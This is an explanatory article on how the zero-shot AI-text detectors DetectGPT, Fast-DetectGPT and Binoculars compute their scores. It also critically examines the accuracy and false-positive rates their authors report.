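# DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars: how zero-shot detectors of AI text work and how accurate they are

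## What does a zero-shot detector measure, and what does an AUROC figure mean?

AI-text detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Zero-shot detectors do this without training on labelled human and machine texts. They run the passage through one or more existing language models and combine the probabilities that those models assign to its words into a single score. DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, from 2023 and 2024, are well-known examples. Researchers usually report the accuracy of such detectors as an AUROC, a number between 0 and 1 that is easy to misread.

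### Log-perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in a text, the model takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it and repeats the step. To score an existing text, the program looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually appears in it.

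Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. For a text of L tokens, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, define it as

log-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the token at position i and the sum runs over all positions. Suppose that a text has four tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.0625. Their negative natural logarithms average 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here 4, as if the model had faced four equally likely options at every step. If the last token had a probability of 0.001 instead, log-perplexity would rise to 2.42 and perplexity to about 11. Researchers call this quantity the model's surprise at the text, and a few unlikely words can raise it a good deal.

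A language model tends to assign higher probabilities to the tokens in its own output than to those in human text, partly because of how its output is sampled. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, observe that most systems sample from the most likely tokens because fluent output seems to require it. The size of the effect depends on the sampling rule. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, used OpenAI's GPT-2 Large to generate 5,000 passages with each of several rules, then scored the passages with the same model.

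| Text | How the program picks each token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | takes the likeliest token every time | 1.50 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | draws from the 40 likeliest tokens | 6.88 |
| Temperature 0.9 | draws from the whole distribution, slightly sharpened | 10.25 |
| Human text | | 12.38 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | draws from the smallest set of tokens that holds 95% of the probability | 13.13 |
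| Pure sampling | draws from the whole distribution, unchanged | 22.73 |

Two of these rules produced text more surprising than human writing. The difference was slight for nucleus sampling and large for pure sampling, which picked more unlikely tokens. Even the result for pure sampling depends on which human texts are used for comparison. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) also sampled from GPT-2 without restriction, but in 86% of pairs of one human and one machine news article, the machine article had the higher average log-probability. The results may well differ because Holtzman and colleagues took their human passages from a held-out part of the web collection on which OpenAI had trained GPT-2, while Mitchell and colleagues used news articles from a separate dataset.

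The other part of the reason is how people write. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so their prose seldom stays predictable for many words in a row. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue similarly in *Fast-DetectGPT* that an individual writer chooses words for their meaning and context, whereas a model follows the statistics of many writers at once.

Training a model to be a chat assistant seems to widen the gap. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports the entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is the expected surprise at the next token under the model's own distribution. The median per token was 0.02 nats (units of natural logarithm) on the model's own chat output and 1.74 on ordinary web text. The gap may not be that large in detection, because the web text lacked the chat formatting, which itself lowers entropy a lot, and detectors normally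 receive text without it.

Low log-perplexity is only indirect evidence that a machine wrote a text. *Language Models* (2023), an introduction for general readers, notes that text from a model's training data can come close to the lowest possible perplexity of 1, and humans wrote much of that text. A detector can also mistake machine text for human text because it usually lacks the prompt. An odd request produces odd combinations of words, and Hans and colleagues point out that these have high perplexity when a model scores the answer without the request.

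### The scores that came before DetectGPT

Four simple scores preceded DetectGPT, and all are still useful as baselines. Average log-probability is log-perplexity with the sign reversed, so a high value suggests machine text. Average token rank is the average position of the actual tokens when the vocabulary is sorted from most to least probable at each step, and a low rank suggests machine text. Log-rank averages the logarithms of those ranks, which keeps a few very rare words from dominating the result. Entropy averages the model's uncertainty before each token, regardless of which token follows.

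Gehrmann and colleagues built probability, rank and entropy into GLTR, a tool that colours each word by its rank. Human texts in their sample used words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions 2.41 times as often as generated texts did. The accuracy of 35 students at telling real passages from generated ones rose from 54% to 72% when they could see the colours. Entropy was the least dependable of the four scores. Gehrmann and colleagues expected machine text to have low entropy, but Mitchell and colleagues more often found the opposite and so treated high entropy as a sign of machine text.

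### Zero-shot and trained, white-box and black-box

A trained detector is a classifier trained on labelled examples of human and machine text. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) compared trained and zero-shot detectors on text from GPT-2. On text written with top-k sampling, a zero-shot threshold on total probability was right 83% to 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A simple trained classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached at least 93% on the same kind of text. A fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model that reads text but does not generate it, reached about 95% on output from the largest GPT-2.

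Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons for using a zero-shot detector instead of a trained one. Trained detectors tend to overfit to the topics in their training data, and they need new training for each new source model (the model that wrote the machine text). A zero-shot detector avoids both problems, at least in principle, because it has no training examples to overfit. But "zero-shot" describes only how the detector computes its score. The detector still needs a cutoff, which is often chosen using labelled data. Hans and colleagues, for instance, chose theirs to maximise accuracy on a mixture of human and machine texts.

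Detection settings also differ in which model supplies the probabilities. In the white-box setting, the detector uses the source model's own probabilities for the text. This does not require access to the model's weights. According to Mitchell and colleagues, most public interfaces to language models in 2023 could score a text this way, though ChatGPT's could not. In the black-box setting, which includes checking an essay of unknown origin, the source model's probabilities are unavailable, so a surrogate model scores the text.

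Bao and colleagues justify the use of surrogates by assuming that language models share features because they all learn from vast amounts of human writing. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) provides some evidence for this. It scored ChatGPT's answers with the small version of GPT-2, a much older model, and found that their perplexity was concentrated at low values, while human answers had a long tail of high values. But a surrogate can also reduce accuracy. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and still scored the text with the original model, accuracy fell to 76%. Surrogates remain common. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), for example, the simplest detector is average log-likelihood under the open model Llama-3-8B.

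### Error rates and AUROC

The user of a detector picks a threshold and treats every text that scores above it as machine-written. (Low log-perplexity points to a machine, so the user first reverses its sign.) The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much without the other.

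The choice of threshold can greatly change how many human texts a detector wrongly flags. *Who Writes What* (2025) repeats a calculation from RAID, a large benchmark for AI-text detectors, in which a detector based on GLTR wrongly flagged 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5, 21.0% at 0.75 and 0.05% at 0.95.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR at every threshold. AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Average log-probability ordered 86% of the news pairs correctly, which is an AUROC of 0.86. A value below 0.5 means that human texts tend to get the more machine-like scores. When Mitchell and colleagues treated high entropy as a sign of machine text, they got an average AUROC of 0.38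 on short stories. The opposite rule would have scored 0.62.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still perform badly at the thresholds people would want to use. In an invented set of 100 human and 100 machine texts, five of the human texts score as more machine-like than every machine text, and the other 95 score below every machine text. The detector correctly orders 95 × 100 = 9,500 of the 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of one human and one machine text, so its AUROC is 0.95. If a school accepts an FPR of at most 1%, the detector may wrongly flag only one human text in this set. Any threshold low enough to catch a machine text also flags the five human texts above it, which makes the FPR at least 5%, so the TPR at an FPR of 1% is zero.

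A different detector could have the same AUROC and be very useful. Suppose 95 machine texts score above every human text and the other five score below all of them. Again, 9,500 of the 10,000 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.95, but this detector can catch 95% of the machine texts without flagging any human texts.

Real detectors can have a high AUROC and still miss most AI texts at a low FPR. Hans and colleagues tested log-perplexity alone, computed with a Llama-2 model, on student essays. The AUROC was 0.99, but the TPR fell from 90% at an FPR of 1% to 42% at an FPR of 0.1%. David (2026), in *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, found a larger gap when he ran Binoculars on news articles by GPT-4o. The AUROC was 0.97, but the TPR was only 1% at an FPR of 1%, which is no better than flagging articles at random.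 For this reason, *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, uses the TPR at an FPR of 1% as its main measure and AUROC as a secondary one. Hans and colleagues use a much stricter FPR of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000 wrongly flagged.

How much the difference between an FPR of 1% and one of 0.01% matters in practice depends on the base rate, the share of texts that are machine-written. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 1,000 are machine-written, with a detector whose TPR is 90%. The detector correctly flags 900 essays. At an FPR of 1%, it also flags 90 of the 9,000 human essays, so one in eleven flagged essays is human-written. At an FPR of 0.01%, the expected number of human essays flagged is 0.9. If only 100 of the 10,000 essays were machine-written, the detector with an FPR of 1% would flag 90 of them and 99 human essays.

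DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford University published in 2023, compares the log-probability of a text with that of slightly rewritten versions. Fast-DetectGPT, which Bao and colleagues introduced later that year, replaces the rewrites with alternative tokens drawn in the same contexts. Binoculars, which Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides a text's log-perplexity by a measure of how far two models' predictions diverge on that text.

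## How do DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars compute their scores?

Some texts are harder to predict than others, whoever wrote them, so log-probability alone is an unreliable sign of AI authorship. Each of the three detectors compares a text's log-probability with a reference value computed for that text. The calculations below use one invented 100-token passage with a log-probability of −220, or a log-perplexity of 2.20.

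### DetectGPT

DetectGPT is based on Mitchell and colleagues' hypothesis that light rewrites of a model's text should usually be less probable under that model than the original. If a person wrote the text, the rewrites should be about as probable as the original on average. Most changes make a model's output less probable because it already consists of wording to which the model assigns high probability, which is not necessarily true of a person's writing.

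The detector tests this in five steps:

1. Mask random two-word spans that together cover about 15% of the words. In a 300-word article, that is about 22 spans.
2. Fill the gaps with T5, a Google model trained to restore missing pieces of text.
3. Repeat this until there are about 100 rewrites, and compute the log-probability of each with the scoring model.
4. Subtract the average log-probability of the rewrites from that of the original.
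5. Divide the result by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log-probabilities, and flag the text if the quotient exceeds a threshold.

The difference in step 4 is the perturbation discrepancy:

perturbation discrepancy = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

Here x is the original text and x̃ is a rewrite. Suppose rewrites of the invented passage have an average log-probability of −232 and a standard deviation of 6. The discrepancy is −220 − (−232) = 12, and dividing it by the standard deviation gives a final score of 12/6 = 2.

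Rewrites of some passages vary much more than rewrites of others, and step 5 adjusts for this. Bao and colleagues found that the adjustment raised DetectGPT's average AUROC by 0.017. Mitchell and colleagues describe the step as dividing by the standard deviation, but their printed pseudocode divides by its square root, which looks like a mistake.

### The link to curvature

The "probability curvature" in DetectGPT's full title refers to the curvature of a function f(x), the log-probability of a text x. At a peak, f decreases in every direction, and its second derivatives along those directions are negative. For a function of many variables, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, H. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, measures the overall curvature at a point.

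Hutchinson's trace estimator finds the trace without computing the whole matrix. Take a random vector z whose components are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

tr(H) = E[zᵀHz]

where E denotes the average over many draws of z. The product of two different components averages 0 and the square of each component averages 1, so only the diagonal of H is left. The term zᵀHz is the second derivative of f along z, and three values of f are enough to approximate it:

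zᵀHz ≈ [f(x + hz) + f(x − hz) − 2f(x)] / h²

Mitchell and colleagues set the step size h to 1. They also assume that the noise is symmetric, meaning that z and −z are equally likely. In that case f(x + z) and f(x − z) have the same average, and the two formulas combine into

−tr(H)/2 ≈ f(x) − E[f(x + z)]

The right-hand side is the height at a point minus the average height nearby, and the perturbation discrepancy has the same form. The invented passage's discrepancy of 12 would correspond to a trace of about −24.

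This derivation is an interpretation of the score and does not prove that DetectGPT measures curvature. Text is discrete, so f has no derivatives in the ordinary sense, and adding a vector z to a sentence has no meaning. T5's edits are also not symmetric. If T5 replaces "rusty bicycle" with "old car", no opposite edit corresponds to −z. Without symmetry, the slope of f does not cancel out of the average, and the discrepancy mixes slope with curvature. For example, T5 may replace a person's unusual phrase with a common one, which gives the rewrite a higher log-probability than the original.

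Mitchell and colleagues apply the derivation to text by imagining that T5 first picks a nearby point in a continuous space of meanings and then turns that point into words. This also explains why they rewrite with T5 instead of swapping words at random, which produces gibberish and lowers the log-probability of almost any text, human or machine. The detector works as long as machine texts lose more log-probability than human texts when T5 rewrites them, whether or not the derivation holds.

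### Fast-DetectGPT

DetectGPT is slow because T5 has to write the 100 rewrites and the scoring model then has to process each one from scratch, since every edit changes the context of the tokens after it. Fast-DetectGPT avoids this by leaving the text unchanged. At each position, a sampling model proposes other tokens that could have followed the same preceding words, and a scoring model supplies their probabilities. In "The cat sat on the mat", the alternatives to "sat" might include "slept", but the alternatives to "mat" still follow "The cat sat on the". The alternatives don't have to make sense together as a sentence, because none of them becomes context for another.

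The score, which Bao and colleagues call conditional probability curvature, is

score = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

where μ is the average total log-probability of the alternatives and σ is its standard deviation. By default, Bao and colleagues estimate both from 10,000 random draws. Because the draws at different positions are independent, exact formulas also exist. Let qⱼ(v) and pⱼ(v) be the probabilities that the sampling model and the scoring model give to token v at position j. Then

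μⱼ = Σᵥ qⱼ(v) log pⱼ(v)

μ = Σⱼ μⱼ

σ² = Σⱼ [Σᵥ qⱼ(v) (log pⱼ(v))² − μⱼ²]

The sums over v run through the whole vocabulary. *Glimpse* (2024), a later paper that applies the method to proprietary models, gives an example in which a single model does both jobs and the three most likely tokens at one position have probabilities of 0.37, 0.24 and 0.11. The first token contributes 0.37 × log 0.37 = −0.37 to μⱼ, the second −0.34 and the third −0.24. The rest of the vocabulary adds further small terms.

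If the same model fills both roles, a single forward pass (one run of the model over the text) gives every probability these formulas use. Two different models require one pass each. The exact version is about 10% faster than the one that uses random draws, with almost identical accuracy.

Bao and colleagues timed DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT on news texts from five source models, using one Tesla A100 graphics processor and excluding the time to load the models. DetectGPT with 100 rewrites took 79,113 seconds, or about 22 hours. Fast-DetectGPT took 233 seconds and was about 340 times as fast.

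For the invented passage, suppose the alternatives have an average total log-probability of −250 and a standard deviation of 15. The score is then (−220 + 250)/15 = 2. DetectGPT's score was also 2, but the two numbers are on different scales, because DetectGPT uses the standard deviation among rewrites and Fast-DetectGPT uses the standard deviation among alternative tokens. In tests on news passages, Bao and colleagues found that machine texts typically scored around 3 and human texts close to 0.

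DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT both assume that machine text sits near a peak in probability, but the two papers use opposite signs for the curvature there. Mitchell and colleagues (DetectGPT) call it negative, following the usual convention in calculus, where the second derivative at a peak is negative. Bao and colleagues (Fast-DetectGPT) call it positive because their score is positive when a text is more probable than its alternatives.

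When the same model samples and scores, −μ is the sum of the model's entropies over all positions. The numerator is then the text's log-probability plus its entropy, which are two of the old baseline scores. Bao and colleagues had not expected such a simple combination to work so well, and they attribute this to μⱼ giving each token its own baseline. A rare name after "Dr." has a low probability, but so do most other names in that position, and subtracting μⱼ removes much of this variation. In ChatGPT's news articles, the subtraction reduced the standard deviation of the log-probability per token from 2.19 to 1.63. Dividing by σ mattered much less, adding only 0.002 to the average AUROC.

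For text of unknown origin, Bao and colleagues sampled with GPT-J and scored with GPT-Neo-2.7B, two open models from the research group EleutherAI. According to *SPADE* (2026), the project now proposes the newer Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version in its code repository.

### Binoculars

Hans and colleagues designed Binoculars to address what they call the capybara problem, in which an odd prompt can make machine text look human to a detector that can't see the prompt. Their example is a few sentences that GPT-4 wrote when asked about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. Human text can also look machine-written, since a prompt of "1, 2, 3," leads to "4, 5, 6", which is very predictable whoever writes it.

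The remedy is to estimate how surprising a text of this kind should be. Binoculars does this with cross-perplexity, the average cross-entropy between the next-token predictions of two models on the same text:

cross-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σⱼ Σᵥ qⱼ(v) log pⱼ(v)

Binoculars score = log-perplexity / cross-perplexity

L is the number of tokens, and p is the model used to compute log-perplexity. At each position, the denominator averages how unlikely q's predicted tokens are under p. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text, because the actual tokens were more likely under p than q's predictions were. The two models must share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that their predictions refer to the same vocabulary.

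By default, q is Falcon-7B, an open model from the Technology Innovation Institute, and p is Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions. The capybara text had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine texts. Its Binoculars score was 0.73, which implies a cross-perplexity of about 3.0. That score is below the threshold of 0.901 that Hans and colleagues use, so Binoculars correctly flagged the text as machine-written. DetectGPT gave it 0.14, just under its threshold of 0.17, and misclassified it as human-written.

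The correction for odd prompts is only partial. When the word "capybara" first appears, the actual surprise jumps, but the expected surprise at that position depends only on the words before it and may well be low. The correction helps with later words, because once "capybara" is in the context, the models become less certain about what follows and the expected surprise rises along with the actual surprise.

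Hans and colleagues also scored eleven famous texts that language models may have memorised. Five of them show how the ratio works:

| Text | Log-perplexity | Cross-perplexity | Binoculars score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Excerpt from the *Cosmos* series | 2.39 | 2.83 | 0.85 |
| Bob Dylan, "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.99 |
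| Bob Dylan, "To Fall in Love with You" (unreleased) | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 |

"Blowin' in the Wind" would look far more machine-like than the *Cosmos* excerpt by log-perplexity alone. The Binoculars ratio reverses the order because the song was easy to predict in general, and its actual words were only slightly easier to predict than expected. Binoculars still wrongly flags the Constitution and the *Cosmos* excerpt as machine-written. Strings of random tokens averaged about 1.35, well above the average of about 1 for human text.

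Binoculars can also run with one model in both roles. Its denominator, the cross-entropy, equals the entropy of q plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and p, which measures how far their predictions differ. With one model, the divergence is zero, so the denominator is that model's entropy. Hans and colleagues found that Falcon-7B alone was competitive, but the default pair did better. When they trained a copy of Falcon-7B on instructions and used it as p, detection improved almost steadily with more training. This may be because instruction training makes p assign higher probability to chatbot prose, while q, without that training, still spreads its probability over a wider range of continuations.

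### How Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars are related

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both compare a text's actual surprise, S = −log p(x), with its expected surprise, E = −μ, both summed over the whole text. Fast-DetectGPT computes (E − S)/σ and Binoculars computes S/E. The table shows both scores, computed with one model in both roles, for the invented machine passage and for an invented human passage with a log-probability of −250. The two passages have the same expected surprise and a σ of 15.

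| | Machine passage | Human passage |
|---|---|---|
| Actual surprise, S | 220 | 250 |
| Expected surprise, E | 250 | 250 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, (E − S)/σ | 2 | 0 |
| Binoculars, S/E | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Since E and σ are positive, S/E is below 1 exactly when S is smaller than E, which is exactly when (E − S)/σ is above 0. The scores are also linked by an equation:

Fast-DetectGPT score = (E/σ) × (1 − Binoculars score)

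For the machine passage, this gives (250/15) × 0.12 = 2.

Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026), in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, write both scores in one notation for two models. The same argument applies to the two-model case if both detectors use the same pair in the same roles. *When Less is More* (2026) derives a simpler single-model score, the average of S − E per token, which is the numerator of Fast-DetectGPT's formula with the sign reversed and no division by σ.

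The detectors can flag different texts even though their scores share a dividing line. Binoculars' threshold of 0.901 requires the actual surprise to be about 10% below the expected surprise, and Fast-DetectGPT needs its own threshold. The two scores also respond differently to length. If the invented machine passage were twice as long with the same statistics per token, S and E would both double and the Binoculars score would stay at 0.88. But the Fast-DetectGPT score would rise from 2 to 2.8 because σ grows only with the square root of the length, so the same tendency over more tokens counts as stronger evidence.

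Division also gives more weight to small differences in very predictable text. The Constitution's actual surprise was 0.21 per token below its expected surprise, and the *Cosmos* excerpt's was 0.44 below. *Cosmos* therefore looks more machine-like when expected surprise is subtracted from actual surprise, before any division by σ, but the Constitution looks more machine-like when actual surprise is divided by expected surprise.

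Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, ran Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars with the same pair of Llama-3.2-3B models, and Binoculars did better at most sampling settings. They suggest that Binoculars handles unlikely tokens better because it computes the cross-entropy exactly, while Fast-DetectGPT estimates it from random draws. *MOSAIC* (2024) describes the difference between the methods in the same way. But Bao and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between the exact and sampled versions of their Fast-DetectGPT score, so this explanation is unlikely.

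Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both compare a text's actual surprise with its expected surprise, so they can miss machine text that is no more predictable than expected. If text is sampled from a model without restriction and the same model scores it in both roles with the same context, the two values are equal on average. The text should then score about 0 on Fast-DetectGPT and about 1 on Binoculars, like human writing. Cautious sampling can make text more predictable than expected, and Bao and colleagues suspect that chat training does too, by pushing models towards likely tokens.

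Dubois and colleagues' results fit this account. They varied the temperature, a setting that shifts probability towards likely tokens when it is below 1 and towards unlikely ones when it is above 1. When they raised it from 0.9 to 1.1, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.37 and Binoculars' from 0.94 to 0.02. At 1.1, Binoculars almost always rated human texts as more machine-like than machine texts.

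## What accuracy and false positive rates did the authors report?

Mitchell and colleagues measured DetectGPT's accuracy only by AUROC. Bao and colleagues reported AUROC for Fast-DetectGPT, as well as its true positive rate on stories at a false positive rate of 1%. Hans and colleagues made the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.01% their main result for Binoculars. Measuring such low false positive rates takes many human-written texts, and the test sets were fairly small.

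### DetectGPT

Mitchell and colleagues used between 150 and 500 examples in each test, half human-written and half machine-written. They usually produced the machine texts by giving the source model the first 30 tokens of a human text and letting it continue. This kept the two groups similar in topic, so a detector could not succeed just by recognising the subject.

The main tests were white-box and used 500 examples, five open source models and three kinds of writing: news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories from a Reddit forum. The table gives DetectGPT's AUROC for each combination of model and writing. The last row shows log-rank, the strongest of the older scores.

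| Source model | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| OPT (2.7 billion) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| DetectGPT, average | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Log-rank, average | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The paper's abstract highlights the result on news articles by GPT-NeoX, where DetectGPT scored 0.95 and the best older method scored 0.81, the largest improvement in any of the 15 combinations. On Wikipedia text from the same model, DetectGPT scored 0.79, only 0.03 above log-rank. On stories from that model, log-rank scored 0.95 and DetectGPT 0.93.

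The drop on Wikipedia text may occur because models memorise articles from their training data, which makes the human originals look machine-written. According to Bao and colleagues, GPT-2's training data excluded Wikipedia, while GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were trained on the Pile, a large collection that includes it. When the researchers ran DetectGPT on the 13-billion-parameter Llama, which was also trained on Wikipedia, its AUROC was 0.81 on news but 0.52 on Wikipedia text, barely above chance. These models also differ in size and other training data, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

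Mitchell and colleagues also tested two much larger models, using 150 human and 150 machine texts per dataset. For OpenAI's GPT-3, DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.84 on answers to biomedical questions, 0.84 on news and 0.87 on stories. For AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 Jumbo, it was 0.77, 0.84 and 0.84. DetectGPT averaged 0.83 across the six tests, and a RoBERTa detector that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 output averaged 0.82. That is effectively a tie, since an AUROC of 0.84 from samples of this size has a margin of error of about 0.05 either way. The RoBERTa detector did clearly better on GPT-3's news articles, with 0.92 against DetectGPT's 0.84.

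Changing the sampling rule made little difference. With top-k or nucleus sampling, DetectGPT's average AUROC stayed between 0.93 and 0.98. Editing the machine text lowered the AUROC more. When Mitchell and colleagues had T5 replace five-word spans in machine-written news articles to simulate human revision, the AUROC fell steadily but was still above 0.8 with nearly a quarter of the text replaced.

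### Fast-DetectGPT

Bao and colleagues repeated the white-box comparison with the same five source models and three kinds of writing. Averaged over all 15 combinations, DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.9554 and Fast-DetectGPT's was 0.9887. The abstract describes this as a relative improvement of around 75%, which comes from the following calculation:

(0.9887 − 0.9554) / (1 − 0.9554) = 0.0333 / 0.0446 ≈ 75%

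The 75% therefore means that Fast-DetectGPT closed 75% of the gap between DetectGPT's AUROC and a perfect score. The absolute gain was 0.033. Given pairs of one human and one machine text, DetectGPT ranked about 4.5% of the pairs in the wrong order and Fast-DetectGPT about 1.1%. This does not mean that Fast-DetectGPT catches 75% more machine texts.

Most of the gain came from Wikipedia text, where the average rose from 0.92 to 0.99 and the score for GPT-NeoX, the weakest case in the table above, rose from 0.79 to 0.96. Scores on news and stories had less room to improve and rose by 0.013 and 0.019. On four other open models, including two versions of Llama, DetectGPT averaged 0.84 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.96. The formula again gives a relative improvement of about 76%, although the absolute gain of 0.12 is more than three times the earlier one.

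Bao and colleagues also report error rates for ChatGPT's stories, which they scored with surrogate models. Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of these stories at an FPR of 1% and 98% at an FPR of 10%. The paper's introduction gives a lower detection rate for ChatGPT's content, 80% at an FPR of 1%.

The test had only 150 human stories, so an FPR of 1% corresponds to one or two stories. One unusually predictable human story could shift the threshold and therefore the TPR. Even if the detector wrongly flagged only one of the 150, the true FPR could be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence.

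### Binoculars and the 0.01% claim

Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars detects over 90% of texts by ChatGPT (the chat versions of GPT-3.5) at a false positive rate of 0.01%. They tested it on news articles, stories and student essays from datasets that other researchers had built for Ghostbuster, a trained detector. The table compares Binoculars with log-perplexity, using the Falcon models for both.

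| Texts | Detector | TPR at 0.01% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Binoculars | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| News | Log-perplexity | 65% | 77% | 90% |
| Stories | Binoculars | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| Stories | Log-perplexity | 86% | 86% | 94% |
| Essays | Binoculars | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Essays | Log-perplexity | 78% | 78% | 88% |

Binoculars clearly beat log-perplexity, and its TPR at an FPR of 1% was excellent on all three sets. The TPRs at an FPR of 0.01% are much less certain. The news set has only 2,500 human texts, so a single false positive would give an FPR of 0.04%, and staying under 0.01% requires having none. The 95% for news is therefore the TPR at zero false positives in 2,500 texts.

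Zero false positives in a sample does not imply a true rate of zero, or of 0.01%. If the true FPR is p, the probability of seeing none in 2,500 independent human texts is (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.12%:

(1 − 0.0012)²⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At 95% confidence, the news result is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.12%, twelve times the advertised 0.01%. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% at the same confidence would require testing about 30,000 human texts without a false positive.

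The true rate is also likely to be above 0.01%, because the cutoff depends on the same human texts used to measure the FPR. If the cutoff sits at the most machine-like of the 2,500 human articles, a new article from the same source has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of looking even more machine-like, so the expected FPR is about 0.04%.

Hans and colleagues state a size only for the news set, but the stories and essays sets were probably smaller. On both of those sets, Binoculars and every other score in the comparison have the same TPR at an FPR limit of 0.01% as at 0.1%, while on news the TPR differs for most scores. This would be expected if the stories and essays sets each had fewer than 1,000 human texts, because a single false positive would then exceed either limit. Even with no false positives in so few texts, the true FPR could be 0.3% or more.

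In a footnote, Hans and colleagues defend 0.01% as the smallest false positive rate they could evaluate "to sufficient statistical significance" with their computing resources, but the sample sizes do not support this. Their appendix gives standard errors for the TPR of only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, estimated from 20 random subsamples, each a third the size of the original set. Those errors measure how much the TPR varies when the same texts are resampled, and are little guide to how often the detector would flag human texts outside the set.

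The claim of over 90% also does not hold for every source model. The abstract extends it from ChatGPT to "other LLMs", and an appendix table lists results for the default Falcon pair on what appear to be nine datasets, the three from ChatGPT and six with text by Llama-2 or Falcon. The TPR at an FPR of 0.01% was above 90% in seven of the nine rows. In the other two it was 73% and 23%, although the row with 23% had an AUROC of 0.9975. The table does not label the datasets, but neither figure matches the ChatGPT results, so both rows are probably for text by Llama-2 or Falcon.

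David also argues that evaluations at low FPRs often use too few texts to be reliable. He set and checked the thresholds for his own trained detectors on pools containing millions of human-written documents.

### Which threshold gives which error rate?

Hans and colleagues calculated the TPR at a 0.01% FPR with separate cutoffs for news, stories and essays, each taken from the scores in that test set, rather than with Binoculars' published threshold of 0.901. A person checking a single essay has no such set and must choose a cutoff in advance.

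The 0.901 threshold is meant for that situation. Hans and colleagues chose it for accuracy on balanced data, where wrongly flagging a human text is as bad as missing a machine text, so its FPR may be much higher than one in 10,000. When they tested a fixed threshold on ChatGPT's texts, they chose the threshold without using the ChatGPT datasets, which made the test fairer but did not limit the FPR.

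The released Binoculars software seems to offer a choice of thresholds. David mentions that the official code provides reference thresholds for the default Falcon pair, and Hugging Face's *Binoculars* code listing includes a change called "Added detection mode". Anyone who reports an FPR for Binoculars therefore needs to name the threshold as well as the models. A stricter threshold would lower the FPR, but the actual rate on a new kind of writing would still need testing.

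### False positives on particular kinds of human writing

Hans and colleagues cite an earlier study in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. They ran Binoculars on essays from EssayForum, a website where learners of English get help with their writing. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of the original essays and the same share of versions with corrected grammar.

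This is good evidence that grammatical mistakes do not affect the score much. It is weaker evidence that Binoculars treats native and non-native writers alike, because both versions came from the same learners and the test included no native writers. All the essays were human-written, so an accuracy of 99.67% means an FPR of 0.33%, or one essay in 300. That is low, but 33 times the 0.01% in the abstract. Bao and colleagues warn that Fast-DetectGPT, like other detectors built on language models, may wrongly flag non-native writers more often.

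When Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian and Arabic, it produced few false positives but missed much of the machine text. They suspect that the Falcon models are too weak in these languages and that a better multilingual pair of models would help.

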